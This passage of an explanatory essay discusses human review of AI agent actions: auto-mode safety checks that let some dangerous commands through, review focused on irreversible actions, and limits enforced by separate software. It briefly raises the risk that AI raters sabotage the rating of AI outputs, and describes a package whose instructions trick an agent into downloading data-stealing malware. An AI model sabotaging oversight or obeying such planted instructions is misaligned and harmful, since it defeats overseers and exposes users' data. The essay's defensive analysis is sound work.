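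Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its subscription plans in August 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that it is better than constant requests for approval. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. It would also help to know how many harmless commands auto mode blocks, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

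Leaving the checking to another AI carries a risk that average accuracy doesn't measure. Jain and colleagues warn that future systems might sabotage the rating of AI outputs, and so should not have sole charge of it. People can also sabotage their work, but organisations have long experience of guarding against that.

### Reviewing a few irreversible actions

The experiment with dangerous commands shows how poorly people do when each approval is one of dozens. They can do much better when judging safety is the whole task. In the study by Shi and colleagues, groups of three people without AI help identified 89.7% of the unsafe plans in one set of detailed plans for agents. This figure is not directly comparable with the developers' result, because the developers judged commands rather than plans, and a group's majority opinion tends to be more accurate than one person's. Still, the two results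 suggest that the developers did poorly more because of how they were asked than because they could not recognise danger.

An agent's actions also differ greatly in how much harm a review can prevent. If an agent edits a file and the old version is still available, the user can undo a mistake later, so a review saves only the trouble of undoing it. If the agent sends a customer the wrong email, nobody can take it back. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million agent actions, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

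At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions takes about eight that nobody can undo. A user who spent ten seconds approving each action would need almost three hours, and would probably be clicking without reading by the time an important one arrived. If the agent asked only about the eight, she could review them all in 40 minutes at five minutes each, which would give her time to open the list of 400 customers and notice the families.

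Each review takes more effort in the second arrangement, but is far more likely to be worth it. The potential loss is larger, the user has time to find the error, and she can use what she knows about her customers and what she has promised them. She also has fewer chances to block harmless actions by mistake.

An agent's designers need to require review not only for irreversible actions, but also for those that are hard to reverse or exceed what the user has authorised. A refundable payment may still bankrupt a shop before the refund arrives, and publishing a private file does damage even if the user deletes it a minute later. In *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), the designers write down in advance what the agents may do and when they must pause for a person's permission or clarification. Separate software enforces those limits, so they do not depend on the agents to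 follow them.

These limits matter because some dangerous actions look routine. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running a test. The download is a malicious program that steals the user's private data. A person asked to approve it would have little reason to refuse, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.
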